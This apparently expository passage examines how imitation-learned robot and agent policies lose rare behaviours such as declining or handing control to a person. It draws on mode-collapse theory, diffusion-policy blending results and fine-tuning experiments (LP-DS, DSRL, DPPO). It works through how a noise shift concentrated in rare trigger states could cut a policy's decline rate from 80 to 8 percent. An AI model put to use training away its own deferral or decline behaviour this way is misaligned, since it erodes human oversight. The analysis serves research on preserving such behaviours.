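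The Wasserstein loss also penalizes dropping a mode less when that mode is rarer, so rarity remains a problem. Because their reward averaged zero, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues had to use a penalty of 500 when the robot's body hit the ground to discourage it from ending difficult runs early. Applying such a penalty to every run that ended early would also punish an imitator for handing control to a person.

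### Does likelihood training avoid the problem?

Another option is to drop the discriminator and train a more expressive policy to predict the demonstrator's actions, as in behavior cloning. Datres and colleagues studied when such policies represent several modes, and found a different weakness in each of the two main designs.

In the first design, an encoder compresses the demonstrator's action into a latent code, and the policy reconstructs the action from the code and the state. A penalty with weight β keeps the codes close to the distribution the program will later sample them from. If β is too large, the code carries too little information to distinguish the modes. ACT, a widely used robot-cloning method, sets β to 10 by default, and Datres and colleagues warn that this is likely to produce policies with only one mode.

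They also prove how much information the code must carry. With two modes, the minimum is:

H(M) − H(ρ)

H(M) is the uncertainty about which mode the demonstrator will use in a given state, and ρ is the share of cases in which the policy reconstructs the wrong mode. H(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability ρ will occur. With two equally common modes and no errors, the code must carry at least 0.69 nats. If the clerk declines 1 percent of requests and otherwise proceeds, H(M) is 0.056 nats. A code that never stores a decline is wrong 1 percent of the time, so H(ρ) is also 0.056 nats and the minimum is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a policy that never declines.

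The second design includes diffusion policies, which turn random noise directly into actions. Similar noise usually leads to similar actions, so a policy that covers two separate modes has to change sharply somewhere in between. If it changes too gradually, some noise produces a mixture of the two. Datres and colleagues tested a closely related kind of policy, based on flow matching, on four navigation tasks with equally common modes:

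| Task | Modes | Sharpness of change between modes | Noise between modes that gave invalid paths | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | Almost none | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | Almost none | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 55% | 41% |

Good coverage doesn't rule out blending. The policy represented every mode except one in the Corridor task, yet it failed more than half the time on both tasks with 16 modes.

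Rare modes may suffer more from blending. Suppose a driving policy turns one random number from a bell curve into a braking action, and the action shifts from gentle to hard braking as that number changes by 0.2 standard deviations. If both modes are equally common, about 8 percent of actions fall in between, compared with 46 percent in each mode. If hard braking makes up about 1 percent of actions, roughly 0.5 percent fall in between and only 0.8 percent are hard braking. The experiments did not test this, because all their modes were equally common.

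Good results on standard robot tests do not show that a policy keeps several modes. Datres and colleagues estimated an average of only 1.01 to 1.16 modes per state in four common simulation datasets, and policies that predict a single best action performed competitively on them.

### Losing modes during fine-tuning

A policy that has learned several modes can lose them when engineers improve it with reinforcement learning. In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) show this with a point moving in a square that has four equally rewarded goals. They trained a diffusion policy on a million examples of movement toward the nearest goal, and it reached all four.

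Their own method, LP-DS, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It trains a second network to shift the random noise that the policy turns into actions, and sets a limit, δ, on the average squared size of the shift. They compared it with DSRL, which replaces the noise without such a limit on the average shift, and DPPO, which updates the policy's weights:

| Method | Goals the policy still reached |
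|---|---|
| LP-DS, δ = 0.01 | Several, with less direct paths |
| LP-DS, δ = 0.05 | Several, with more direct paths |
| LP-DS, δ = 0.1 | One |
| DSRL | One |
| DPPO | Some of the four |

The reward did not favor any goal over another, so the policy was not giving up worse options. A task with several routes around obstacles gave similar results. LP-DS kept a range of routes with δ at 0.01 or 0.05 but a narrower range at 0.3, and DSRL used a single route.

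A tight limit reduces the improvement in performance. In most of their other experiments, Simsir and Oguz set δ to 0.35, well above the value that left only one goal in this experiment, although the same value can have different effects in different tasks. On a real robot arm, LP-DS raised the number of successful pick-and-place attempts from 18 to 33 out of 40, but this doesn't show whether the arm still used all its earlier ways of doing the task.

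A tight limit may not protect a cautious behavior, because it applies to the average over all states. If trigger states make up 1 percent of all states and the second network shifts the noise only there, a δ of 0.05 allows an average squared shift of 5 in those states, or about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise. If one direction in the noise determines whether the policy declines, this shift could cut the rate of declining from 80 to 8 percent. Even with δ at 0.01, the rate could fall to 44 percent. A separate limit for trigger states would prevent this, but engineers would again need to know which states those are.

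### Protecting a behavior that nobody has labeled

These remedies are all limited because they protect either modes in general or modes that someone has already identified. General remedies, such as the Wasserstein loss or a limit on average change, give rare behaviors little weight. Oversampling and Ess-InfoGAIL's labels can give a rare behavior more weight, but only after someone has found it in the recordings. Inverse probability scaling needs no labels, but it can only reinforce a behavior that the imitator still produces. Risk-averse GAIL responds to runs that score badly, but a run with a missing pause may not score badly.

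Few researchers have tested these remedies on hesitating, deferring or declining. The experiments with unanswerable math problems measured declining directly, but the models learned from a fixed reward, and the researchers already knew which problems the models should decline.
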